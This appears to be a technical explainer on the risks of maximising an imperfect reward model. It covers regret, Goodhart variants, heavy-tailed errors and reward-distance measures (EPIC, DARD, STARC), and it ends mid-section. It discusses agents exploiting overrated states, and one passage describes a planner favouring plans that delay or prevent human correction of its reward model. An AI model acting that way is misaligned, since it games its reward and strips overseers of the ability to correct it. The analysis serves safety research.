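# Is a reward model that is close but imperfect safe to maximise?

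## What does it mean for a reward model to be close but imperfect?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates how highly people would rate an outcome. Developers fit it to a limited number of human judgements and then train another AI system to maximise its scores, because asking a person about every outcome would be far too expensive. Some of the scores will be wrong, so an AI system that searches hard for the highest one may find an outcome that the reward model ranks first but that people would never have chosen. AI safety researchers disagree about how bad such an outcome would be if the reward model were nearly right, partly because "nearly" can refer to several different quantities.

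### States, policies and regret

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent finds its environment in some state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function gives each such step, or transition, a number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the subject, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it, though this may not be the best policy if the room warms slowly.

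The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is the one with the highest J.

Two reward functions matter for a system that learns from people. The true reward, R, is the score people would give an outcome if they judged it fully and correctly. A proxy is any function that an agent maximises in place of the true reward, and a reward model is one kind of proxy. If π* is the best policy according to the true reward and π̂ is the best policy according to the reward model, then

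regret = J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂).

Regret is the true return of the best possible policy minus the true return of π̂, the policy chosen using the reward model. The reward model affects regret only through the choice of π̂. Suppose a thermostat could keep a room comfortable for at most 95 steps out of 100, but the policy chosen using a faulty reward model does so for only 60. If each comfortable step earns a true reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the regret is 35, however highly the reward model scores that policy.

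The true reward is an idealisation. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites work for and against the claim that maximising a reward function can fully describe what people prefer. Assuming that it can makes the problem of approximation easier to see, because there is then a definite true reward from which the reward model can differ.

### How developers fit a reward model

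For some tasks, people can easily recognise success but struggle to define it in a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A person could in principle rate everything the robot does, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much to rate in practice. In the paper's experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. A neural network fitted to these choices supplied the reward for everything the contractors did not watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. While the agent learned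 to raise its predicted reward, contractors compared new clips of its behaviour and the network adjusted to their choices.

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Say the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula yields a probability of about 0.82 that a person will pick A. Training minimises a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the person picks A the penalty is 0.20, and if the person picks B it is 1.70, so a surprising answer pushes the scores much harder than an expected one. Chess ratings work in the same way: the gap between two players'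 Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.82 to about 0.79 and keeps the prediction from ever exceeding 0.95.

Only the difference between scores appears in the formula, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 0.82. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons alone cannot show whether an outcome is good or only better than the alternative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It therefore recommends that developers judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration (whether people pick A in about 82% of the cases where the model predicts 0.82) and the behaviour it produces when used. Held-back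 accuracy is the simplest of these checks. If the model ranks 900 of 1,000 such pairs as people did, its accuracy is 90%. This figure covers only the kinds of pairs in the sample, and it counts slight and gross misjudgements equally.

For language models, the outcome is usually a whole response to a user's prompt. The developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, fitted their reward model to comparisons between responses to about 33,000 prompts. Lambert writes that learning from human preferences is now one of several training stages, and that other stages use rewards a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Reward models are still used where no such check exists, which is also where errors in their scores are hardest to notice.

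### A case with the other faults removed

When people train an AI system on human feedback, raters make mistakes or approve of work that only looks good, and the system may learn some goal other than a high score. To see the effect of reward model errors alone, it helps to assume that none of these problems occur.

Suppose that the human signal is perfect, meaning that people give every outcome they judge its true reward, but that they can judge only a small sample. Developers fit a reward model to the sample and keep refitting it while the agent trains, much as Christiano and colleagues did. Suppose also that the agent maximises the reward model's score and has acquired no other aim. The reward model is accurate on everything that resembles its training data, but it gives wrong scores to some transitions that are off-distribution, or unlike that data.

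Under these assumptions, only errors in the reward model's scores can cause a bad outcome. If the model matched the human signal everywhere, the agent would be maximising the true reward and the regret would be zero. The assumptions are also generous, so a danger that exists under them is unlikely to go away once the raters are fallible too.

Errors in the reward model are harder to correct in time if the agent can plan, meaning it can work out that a series of actions would earn a high score without having tried them. Fresh feedback is a good defence against an agent that learns by trial and error. Each time the agent stumbles on a behaviour with an inflated score, people see clips of it and their feedback lowers the score. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A planning agent, however,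 can go directly to a state unlike any in the earlier comparisons. People then discover the error only after the result has happened, which is too late if the result is permanent.

The pessimistic view of such a result assumes that most strange states, far from anything in the training data, are bad for people, so an agent that ends up in one has probably ended up somewhere terrible. A more hopeful view is that the reward model may be wrong in places but still good enough that the states it scores highest are close to the states people like best. The harm then depends on how close they are, and by what metric. Both views can be right, since most unfamiliar states could be terrible while the few that a good reward model ranks highest are fine. Whether those few are fine depends on the sense in which the reward model is accurate.

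### Four ways to be close

Cross and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls two switches. Each switch sends one train straight or makes it turn. People want both trains to go straight. A single turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they collide. Scores run from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best.

| Setting of the switches | True reward | Reward model |
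|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The reward model is right about three settings out of four, and its favourite is the collision.

"Close" can mean that a reward model has a small error on test data, which is what developers normally measure. If no collision appears among the test comparisons, the model in the table gets them all right, even though maximising it leads to the worst setting, where the true reward is 0.9 lower than at the best.

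Closeness can also mean a small distance between the two functions over all states, tested or not. Formal versions of this distance have to disregard differences that leave behaviour unchanged, such as the added 10 above. The average gap between the columns here is 0.25, which is not small, but the number of settings doubles with every switch. A yard with ten switches has 1,024 settings, and a model that scores just one of them at 1.0 instead of 0.0 has an average gap of about 0.001. Its optimum is still the collision. The largest gap is more informative than the average. If the scores differ by at most 0.05 in every reachable state, the model can overrate the state it scores highest by at most 0.05 and underrate the true best state by at most 0.05, so the true score of the state it scores highest is at most 0.1 below the best. A sample of comparisons cannot guarantee this without some assumption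 about the states outside the sample.

A third candidate is the distance between the two optima as states of the world, meaning how much would have to change to get from the state the model scores highest to the state people like best. Suppose repairs have closed the straight track for train 2, so that train has to turn. The best remaining setting sends train 1 straight, but the model gives its highest score to the setting in which train 1 turns too and the trains collide. The two states differ by only one switch, so they are close if we count switches but far apart if we count injured passengers. Conversely, two entirely different timetables might have true rewards of 0.90 and 0.89. Maximising a reward model that swaps those two scores would lead to a state far from the best one, but with a true reward only 0.01 lower.

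That cost is the regret, and small regret is the kind of closeness people ultimately care about. But a reward model can have small regret and still do badly on the other measures. For example, it could correctly put "both straight" at the top of the table and rank the other three settings in reverse. It would then misjudge three of the six possible pairs, which is no better than chance, yet its regret would be zero because its optimum is the true one. Test error and function distance can also disagree. If the test pairs happen to come from the few states where the model is wrong, test error is high even though the average gap over all states is tiny. None of the four measures implies another without a further assumption, which may have to be as strong as the bound on the largest gap.

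Regret is measured only at the end of the search, and most training stops before then. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined a property that also covers the steps along the way. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. The model with the reversed ranking has zero regret but fails this test, because moving from "only train 2 turns" to the collision raises the score it gives and destroys most of the value.

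### Disappointing and catastrophic optima

A proxy can lead to large regret without being catastrophic, a term that has its own meaning in the technical literature. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever harder drives the expected true value down to the lowest value of any state. For less extreme cases, they call a proxy η-catastrophic if the expected true value ends up at or below a threshold η, whatever the starting point or optimisation method. They describe the gap between the best attainable value and η as the maximum regret, but strictly speaking it is the minimum, because the expected true value can end up below η.

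This definition of catastrophe depends on which states are under consideration. A proxy that leaves a room at the coldest temperature its thermostat permits is catastrophic in the technical sense, even if the people in the room only need warmer clothes. In the debate over advanced AI, the word usually refers to an irreversible loss on the scale of a civilisation, such as human extinction. An optimum that falls well short of the best one is disappointing, but it is not catastrophic in this sense if people are left alive and able to try again.

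An error can add much more to regret if it is irreversible. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing one unit of reward for a single step adds 1 to the regret, while losing one unit at every step from then on adds 100. A reward model that is often wrong about small matters can therefore do little lasting damage, while one that is right almost everywhere could cause the loss of nearly everything by wrongly scoring a single irreversible transition.

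## Why does maximising a reward model lead to the states it gets wrong?

An agent that maximises a reward model's score chooses from the top of the model's ranking, where overrated states are concentrated. Even if the model misjudges only one state in ten thousand, the agent may choose one of those states, whereas an agent choosing at random rarely would. How much true reward the agent loses depends less on the average size of the errors than on how often very large ones occur.

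### The optimiser's curse

Let U be the true reward of an option, X the reward model's error on that option, and V = U + X the score. An option can have a high score because U is high or because X is high, so choosing the option with the highest V favours large positive errors as well as high true reward.

Suppose ten plans each have a true reward of 5, and the reward model scores them with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores will still be about 6.5 on average, because it belongs to the plan the model happens to overrate most, and the agent picks that plan. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. The option that looks best is usually worse than it looks, even when the estimates are right on average.

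When all ten plans are equally good, the curse causes disappointment but no regret, since no other choice would have been better. It causes regret when the plans differ. If one plan has a true reward of 6 and the other nine have 5, an overrated plan will outscore the best one about two times in three, and the agent then gets 1 less than it could have.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

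Regressional Goodhart is essentially the optimiser's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can allow for the noise.

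In extremal Goodhart, the states with extreme scores differ from the ordinary states in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. One cause is a simplification that works only within the observed range. If a model fits a straight line to a slightly curved relationship, its errors are small among familiar states and grow as selection favours more extreme ones. The other cause is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Their readings predict damage well on ordinary days but fail to do so in a severe storm. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation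 gets stronger.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a quantity that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and an agent can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues, uses this example. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, as in the possibly apocryphal story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The models in the *Scaling Laws* experiments were too weak to manipulate the reward model this way, so the paper warns against extrapolating its results to stronger systems.

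The regressional and extremal variants are the easiest to quantify for an agent that aims only for a high score. A regressional error is small and affects every option, while an extremal error can be zero for nearly all options and very large for a few.

### When every score is slightly wrong

Suppose that true rewards follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the errors are normal too, with mean 0 and variance s², and independent of the true rewards. An option has received the score v. For its true reward to be u, the error must be v − u, and the probability density of this combination is proportional to

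exp(−u²/2) × exp(−(v − u)²/(2s²)).

The most probable u is the one that minimises u²/2 + (v − u)²/(2s²). Setting the derivative to zero gives u = (v − u)/s², and hence u = v/(1 + s²). Given v, the true reward is itself normally distributed, so its most probable value is also its mean:

E[U | V = v] = v/(1 + s²).

If s² is 0.01, an option with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of 3.96. Among a million options, the best has an average true reward of 4.86 and the highest-scoring has an average of 4.84, so the regret is about 0.02. Even if s² is 1, so that the scores contain as much noise as information, the highest-scoring option has an average true reward of about 3.4. Searching more options keeps improving the result, because the expected true reward rises in proportion to the score.

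*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by examining whether proxy and goal still correlate among the top-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it remains useful until the selected fraction is smaller than about exp(−1/(2s²)), which is two in 10²² for s² = 0.01.

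A Bayesian correction that divides every score by 1.01 removes the exaggeration but doesn't change the ranking, so the agent picks the same option. The correction changes the choice only if the model is less reliable for some options than for others. Under the formula, a familiar option with a score of 3 and an error variance of 0.01 has an expected true reward of 2.97. An unfamiliar one with a score of 4 and an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of only 2, so the familiar option is better. But to make this correction, developers need to know how unreliable the model is on unfamiliar options, and they may not be able to learn that from data on familiar ones.

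### When a few scores are badly wrong

The same error variance of 0.01 can also come from large errors on a few options. Again, a million options have standard normal true rewards, but now the reward model overrates one option in 10,000 by 10 points and scores the rest exactly. The error variance is 10² × 1/10,000 = 0.01, apart from a negligible correction for the mean error. The correlation between score and true reward is 0.995, as it was with normal errors.

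The model overrates about 100 of the million options by 10 points each. Those options score roughly 7 to 13, while hardly any correctly scored option gets more than 5, so the highest-scoring option is certain to be an overrated one. Because the extra points are the same for all 100, it is the one with the highest true reward among them. Its score is about 12.5 and its true reward about 2.5, while the best of the million options has a true reward of 4.86. The regret is about 2.4, roughly a hundred times as large as with normally distributed errors of the same variance.

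A test on randomly chosen options would probably make the more dangerous model look better. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of the options that model overrates, and the model would then appear perfect. The model with normal errors, by comparison, would miss by about 0.1 on a typical option.

The result gets worse if the overrating has no upper limit. Suppose the model overrates the same fraction of options by at least 5.8 points, and the chance of an overrating larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³. The variance is still 0.01, but the largest of 100 such overratings is typically about 30 points. A difference of one or two points in true reward then hardly affects which option wins, so the winner is almost a random pick, with an average true reward of 0.1.

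The table gives the average true reward of the highest-scoring option for searches of different sizes. The error variance is 0.01 throughout.

| Options searched | Best available | Normal errors | Rare errors of 10 points | Rare errors without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

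A search of 100 options will probably not include an overrated one, so all three models do equally well. With either kind of rare error, searching 10,000 options gives a worse result than a short search. If the overrating is always 10 points, a much longer search recovers some of the loss, because it includes a few overrated options that are also excellent. If the overrating has no limit, a longer search recovers nothing, and the winner's average true reward falls back to 0, the average over all options.

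### Light and heavy tails

The last column differs from the column for normal errors because of the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability of an error falls as its size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly than any exponential function. Normal errors have light tails, so an error above four standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of being above five. Under the power law in the example, an overrating of more than 30 points has a 42% chance of being more than 40, so a search for ever higher scores will gain points from error much more easily than from true reward.

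When a reward model's error is independent of the true reward, the effect of selecting high-scoring options depends on the tails of both distributions. If the error has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the options scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, that average eventually falls back to the average over all options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this distinction to training that penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point.

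El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases in which the true reward lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. With exponential errors, the borderline case, the true reward rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off. If the errors are small, it levels off below 1 by about the size of the average error. With power-law errors, the true reward rises at first and then drops sharply towards 0.5, the average without selection. This happened in their plotted example even though the correlation between proxy and goal was above 0.99 before selection. When the true reward is also heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on whether its tail or the error's tail is heavier.

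El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived a rule of thumb from these results. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a top fraction of options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious. In the million-option example, the correlation is 0.995, which puts the limit at the top 10%, yet taking the best of 100 options did no noticeable harm.

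How bad it is to fall back to the average depends on the options being averaged. A random answer from a language model that already behaves well is an ordinary answer, but a random pick from everything a capable agent could do to the world could be disastrous.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot tell in advance when optimisation will start to do harm, so general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on it. The table supports the premise, since a test on a small sample would not reveal which kind of rare error a model has. The paper also claims that the harmful regime is plausibly the default because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow. This is harder to establish, because the theorems show what follows from each distribution of errors, but not which distributions are common among trained reward models. *The Strong, Weak and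 Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls for empirical work on how often heavy tails occur in real applications.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

If a reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, selecting states with high scores gives, on average, at least as much true reward as picking at random. Among states with the same error, those with the highest scores also have the highest true reward, so selecting them can't lower the average. If the errors depend on the true reward, selecting high scores can do worse than picking at random.

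In the million-option example, suppose the 100 options overrated by 10 points all come from the worst 1,350, whose true rewards are below −3. They still outscore everything else, so the agent picks one with a true reward of about −3. The number and size of the errors are the same as before, but the agent now does far worse than it would by choosing at random. A longer search does not help, because the overrated options no longer include any good ones.

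El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that maximising a reward model can do unlimited damage even when its error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true reward. In their construction, the error has a heavier tail for worse options, so the average true reward of the selected options falls towards minus infinity as selection gets stricter. Checking the error's mean and variance separately for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

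Dependence does much less damage when all the distributions are normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi allowed for a covariance c between the error and the true reward, which is positive if the model tends to overrate good options and negative if it tends to overrate bad ones. When the true reward has variance 1 and the score threshold v is high, they found that

E[U | V > v] ≈ v(1 + c)/(1 + s² + 2c).

With c = 0 the factor is 1/(1 + s²), as in the independent case. If s² is 0.01, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so each extra point of score brings between 0.91 and 1.11 points of true reward. Small, normally distributed errors are therefore safe whether or not they are independent of the true reward. This result requires the true reward to vary more than the error. If the error had a variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 with the true reward, the factor would be −0.25, and a higher score would mean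 a lower true reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also studied a heavy-tailed case in which very large errors occur mainly for options with little true reward. Strict selection then drives the true reward towards zero, the lowest value it can take, which they call the strong Goodhart's law. The true reward falls faster when the tail is lighter. Once the score threshold is very high, doubling it cuts the average true reward to about a quarter in one version, and to about an eighth in another with a somewhat lighter tail. So when errors depend on the true reward, we cannot tell from the weight of the tail alone which reward model is more dangerous.

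In practice, a reward model's errors probably depend on the true reward. Ambitious plans can have very good or very bad effects and are harder to judge than modest ones, so the largest errors are likely to occur on plans whose true reward is very high or very low. The dependence may be favourable for some tasks. For example, people or programs can check a formal proof reliably, however valuable the theorem.

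El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user and adjusts after each response, with designers choosing the size of the adjustments. Their proxy is wrong because it underestimates how much past recommendations change what the user wants. Across randomly drawn adjustment sizes, the correlation between the proxy and the true goal was 0.8. In 100,000 draws, the highest true score was 56,539, but the draw with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986. The extreme values are partly built into the example, because its formula for satisfaction gives up to 100,000 points for a single recommendation that exactly matches the user's current preference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the example as suggestive rather than compelling.

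### Search by trial and search by planning

In the calculations so far, optimisation means picking the highest-scoring option from a fixed set. They don't specify whether the agent has to carry out an option to learn its score. This determines how many errors people can correct before the agent acts on its final choice.

An agent that learns by trying the million options in random order picks an overrated one about once in every 10,000 trials. If people correct the scores as it goes, each error causes one disappointing trial. Once the agent has tried everything and people have corrected about 100 scores, the best option has the highest score.

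A planning agent can score the predicted results of all million options before carrying any out. It then starts with the highest-scoring option, which is an overrated one that nobody has observed. Correcting that score moves the agent on to the next-highest option, which is also overrated. If each correction fixes only one score, the agent will carry out all 100 overrated options before it reaches a correctly scored one. A trial-and-error agent makes the same 100 mistakes, but spread over a million trials. The planning agent would make fewer mistakes if the corrections generalised to other overrated options.

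Planning also makes very large searches easy, since ten successive choices among four actions give about a million plans. An agent that could read the reward model's parameters could calculate which changes to a state raise the score fastest, instead of checking the options one by one. Researchers do the same when they generate images that maximise a classifier's score. Such a search might quickly reach an error that affects one state in a billion, which is hard to find by random sampling.

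A capable planner might also predict that people will correct the reward model once they see the result. Because it compares outcomes using the current model, a future in which people make that correction can score lower than one in which they don't. Plans that delay or prevent the correction can then rank higher, even though the planner's only aim is a high score.

In practice, a planner can choose only states it can reach. Its predictions are also likely to be poor for states unlike any it has seen, so a plan that depends on such a state may fail. A language model that writes 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score is limited too, because it searches only among answers it would ordinarily give. If the reward model overrates one in 10,000 of those answers, the chance that any of the 16 is overrated is about 0.16%. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that typical outputs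 avoid extremal Goodhart, and that the danger comes from optimising hard enough to select atypical ones.

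## How is the distance between two reward functions measured?

A test on sampled outcomes can miss the rare errors that a hard search will find. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the difference between a reward model and the true reward over all transitions as a single number. Ideally, that number would be small exactly when maximising the reward model does little harm.

Ordinary numerical distance doesn't measure how differently two reward functions rank policies. To compute it, we take the difference between the two rewards for each transition, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Suppose a reward function R gives three transitions the values 1, 2 and 2. The distance from R to 100R is 297, although multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which policies are better than others. The distance from 0.001R to −0.001R is only 0.006, yet these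 two functions rank all policies in opposite order, so an agent that maximises one does as badly as possible according to the other.

Developers can also train an agent on the reward model and score its behaviour with the true reward. This takes a lot of compute, and a low score may come from problems in training rather than in the reward model. A high score also doesn't show that the reward model would work in environments where the agent wasn't tested.

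### Changes that leave behaviour the same

A useful distance should be zero between two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, even if they assign different rewards. Mathematicians call such a distance a pseudometric, because a true metric is zero only between identical objects.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone. So does potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

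R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can influence that, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Developers use shaping to speed up training, for example by rewarding a robot for each step towards a distant goal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition to the reward that isn't potential shaping will change the best policies for some reward function in some environment.

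### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both kinds of change. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation begins by rewriting each reward function in a canonical form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

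Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. The term E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s. Raising the potential of s lowers that average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels this effect. The other two terms cancel the effects of the potential of s′ and of any constant added to all rewards.

The next step is to find the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which is a chosen distribution of transitions. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance,

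√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Rescaling a reward does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale.

Suppose a robot can move between a depot and a house or stay where it is. The true reward is 4 each time it brings a parcel from the depot to the house. The reward model has learned to give 4 whenever the robot ends a step at the house. The discount factor is 0.5, and all states and steps have equal weight. The table also includes a shaped version of the true reward, with a potential of 10 at the house and 0 at the depot.

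| Step | True reward | Shaped true reward | Reward model | Canonical form of both true rewards | Canonical form of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Depot to house | 4 | 9 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| House to depot | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| House to house | 0 | −5 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 |

The true reward for the step from depot to house is 4. The average reward is 0 for steps leaving the house, 2 for steps leaving the depot, and 1 for all steps together. The canonical reward is therefore 4 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The shaped version gives the same canonical reward, although its entries are quite different.

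The ordinary distance from the true reward is 12.2 for the harmless shaped version and only 4 for the faulty model. The EPIC distance is 0 for the shaped version and 0.53 for the faulty model, whose canonical reward has a correlation of 0.45 with that of the true reward. An agent that starts at the depot and maximises the faulty model's score delivers one parcel and then stays at the house, which earns a true return of 4. Going back for more parcels would have earned 5.33. The worst policy earns 0, so the regret is a quarter of the range between the best and worst returns.

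Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policy for the reward model, provided that the coverage distribution gives enough weight to the transitions that optimal policies make.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

The formula for the canonical form draws S and S′ independently, so it includes pairs of states that no single step connects. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The grid has at least 10,000 transitions if one step can join any two squares, but fewer than 400 if the agent can only move to a neighbouring square. Even then, computing EPIC exactly requires the reward model's score for all 10,000.

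Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, because a transition that can't happen during training may become possible where developers later use the system. But a learned reward model has no training data on such transitions, so its scores for them are arbitrary, and these scores still affect the EPIC distance. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

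Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, which uses a model of the environment to choose the transitions. Its transformation is

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is one that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. The last term may still pair two states that no step connects, but they are usually close together. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted how well agents trained on learned rewards would perform significantly better than EPIC did.

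Unlike EPIC, DARD depends on the environment, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it. Impossible transitions can still affect the distance. In one counterexample, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give 0 for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. The DARD distance between them is positive, although they can't lead to different behaviour.

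### STARC

This counterexample comes from *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances, each computed by canonicalising two reward functions, normalising them, and measuring the distance between the results.

Canonicalisation removes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among the states that may follow an action. If an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as a reward of 5 in both, so no policy can take advantage of the difference. Canonicalisation also removes rewards for impossible transitions, because those transitions have zero probability. Skalse and Alessandro Abate had already proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and positive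 rescaling. Removing all three therefore leaves exactly the information that determines the ranking.

One canonicalisation, called value-adjusted levelling or VAL, relies on a fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ].

Here V(s) is the return that π would collect from state s onwards, and S′ follows the environment's actual dynamics. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. For the delivery robot, VAL with random actions gives the same canonical numbers as EPIC.

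The normalisation step divides the canonical reward by a measure of its size, which removes differences of scale. If we use ordinary length, the sizes are √5 for the true reward and 4 for the model. The last step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, which is 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 2. That is twice the EPIC distance of 0.53. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC equals half the distance between two normalised canonical rewards if its canonical form and correlation use the same distribution of transitions. In that case, the two methods differ mainly in what canonicalisation removes.

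Two definitions connect such distances with regret. Let J₁ and J₂ be the returns under the reward functions R₁ and R₂, and let range₁ be the difference between the highest and lowest J₁ that any policy can get. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all R₁ and R₂ and for all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

If R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the reward model, switching to any policy that scores at least as high under R₂ can lower the return under R₁ by at most U × d of the range. This bound applies to every change of policy during training as well as to the final optimum.

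A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × range₁ × d(R₁, R₂).

The definition also requires the distance between two reward functions to be zero if both assign the same value to every policy. Soundness means that a small distance implies low worst-case regret, and completeness means that low worst-case regret implies a small distance.

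Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties are equivalent up to constant factors. The second result holds because worst-case regret, as a share of the range, is at least L₁d₁ if d₁ is complete and at most U₂d₂ if d₂ is sound, so d₁ can't exceed (U₂/L₁)d₂. Swapping their roles gives the reverse bound. So no other distance can bound worst-case regret more tightly than a STARC metric, except by a constant factor.

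### Why EPIC is not sound

EPIC's canonical form keeps how a reward function distributes reward among the possible next states. Two reward functions can therefore be almost perfectly correlated if they share a large component that has no effect on behaviour.

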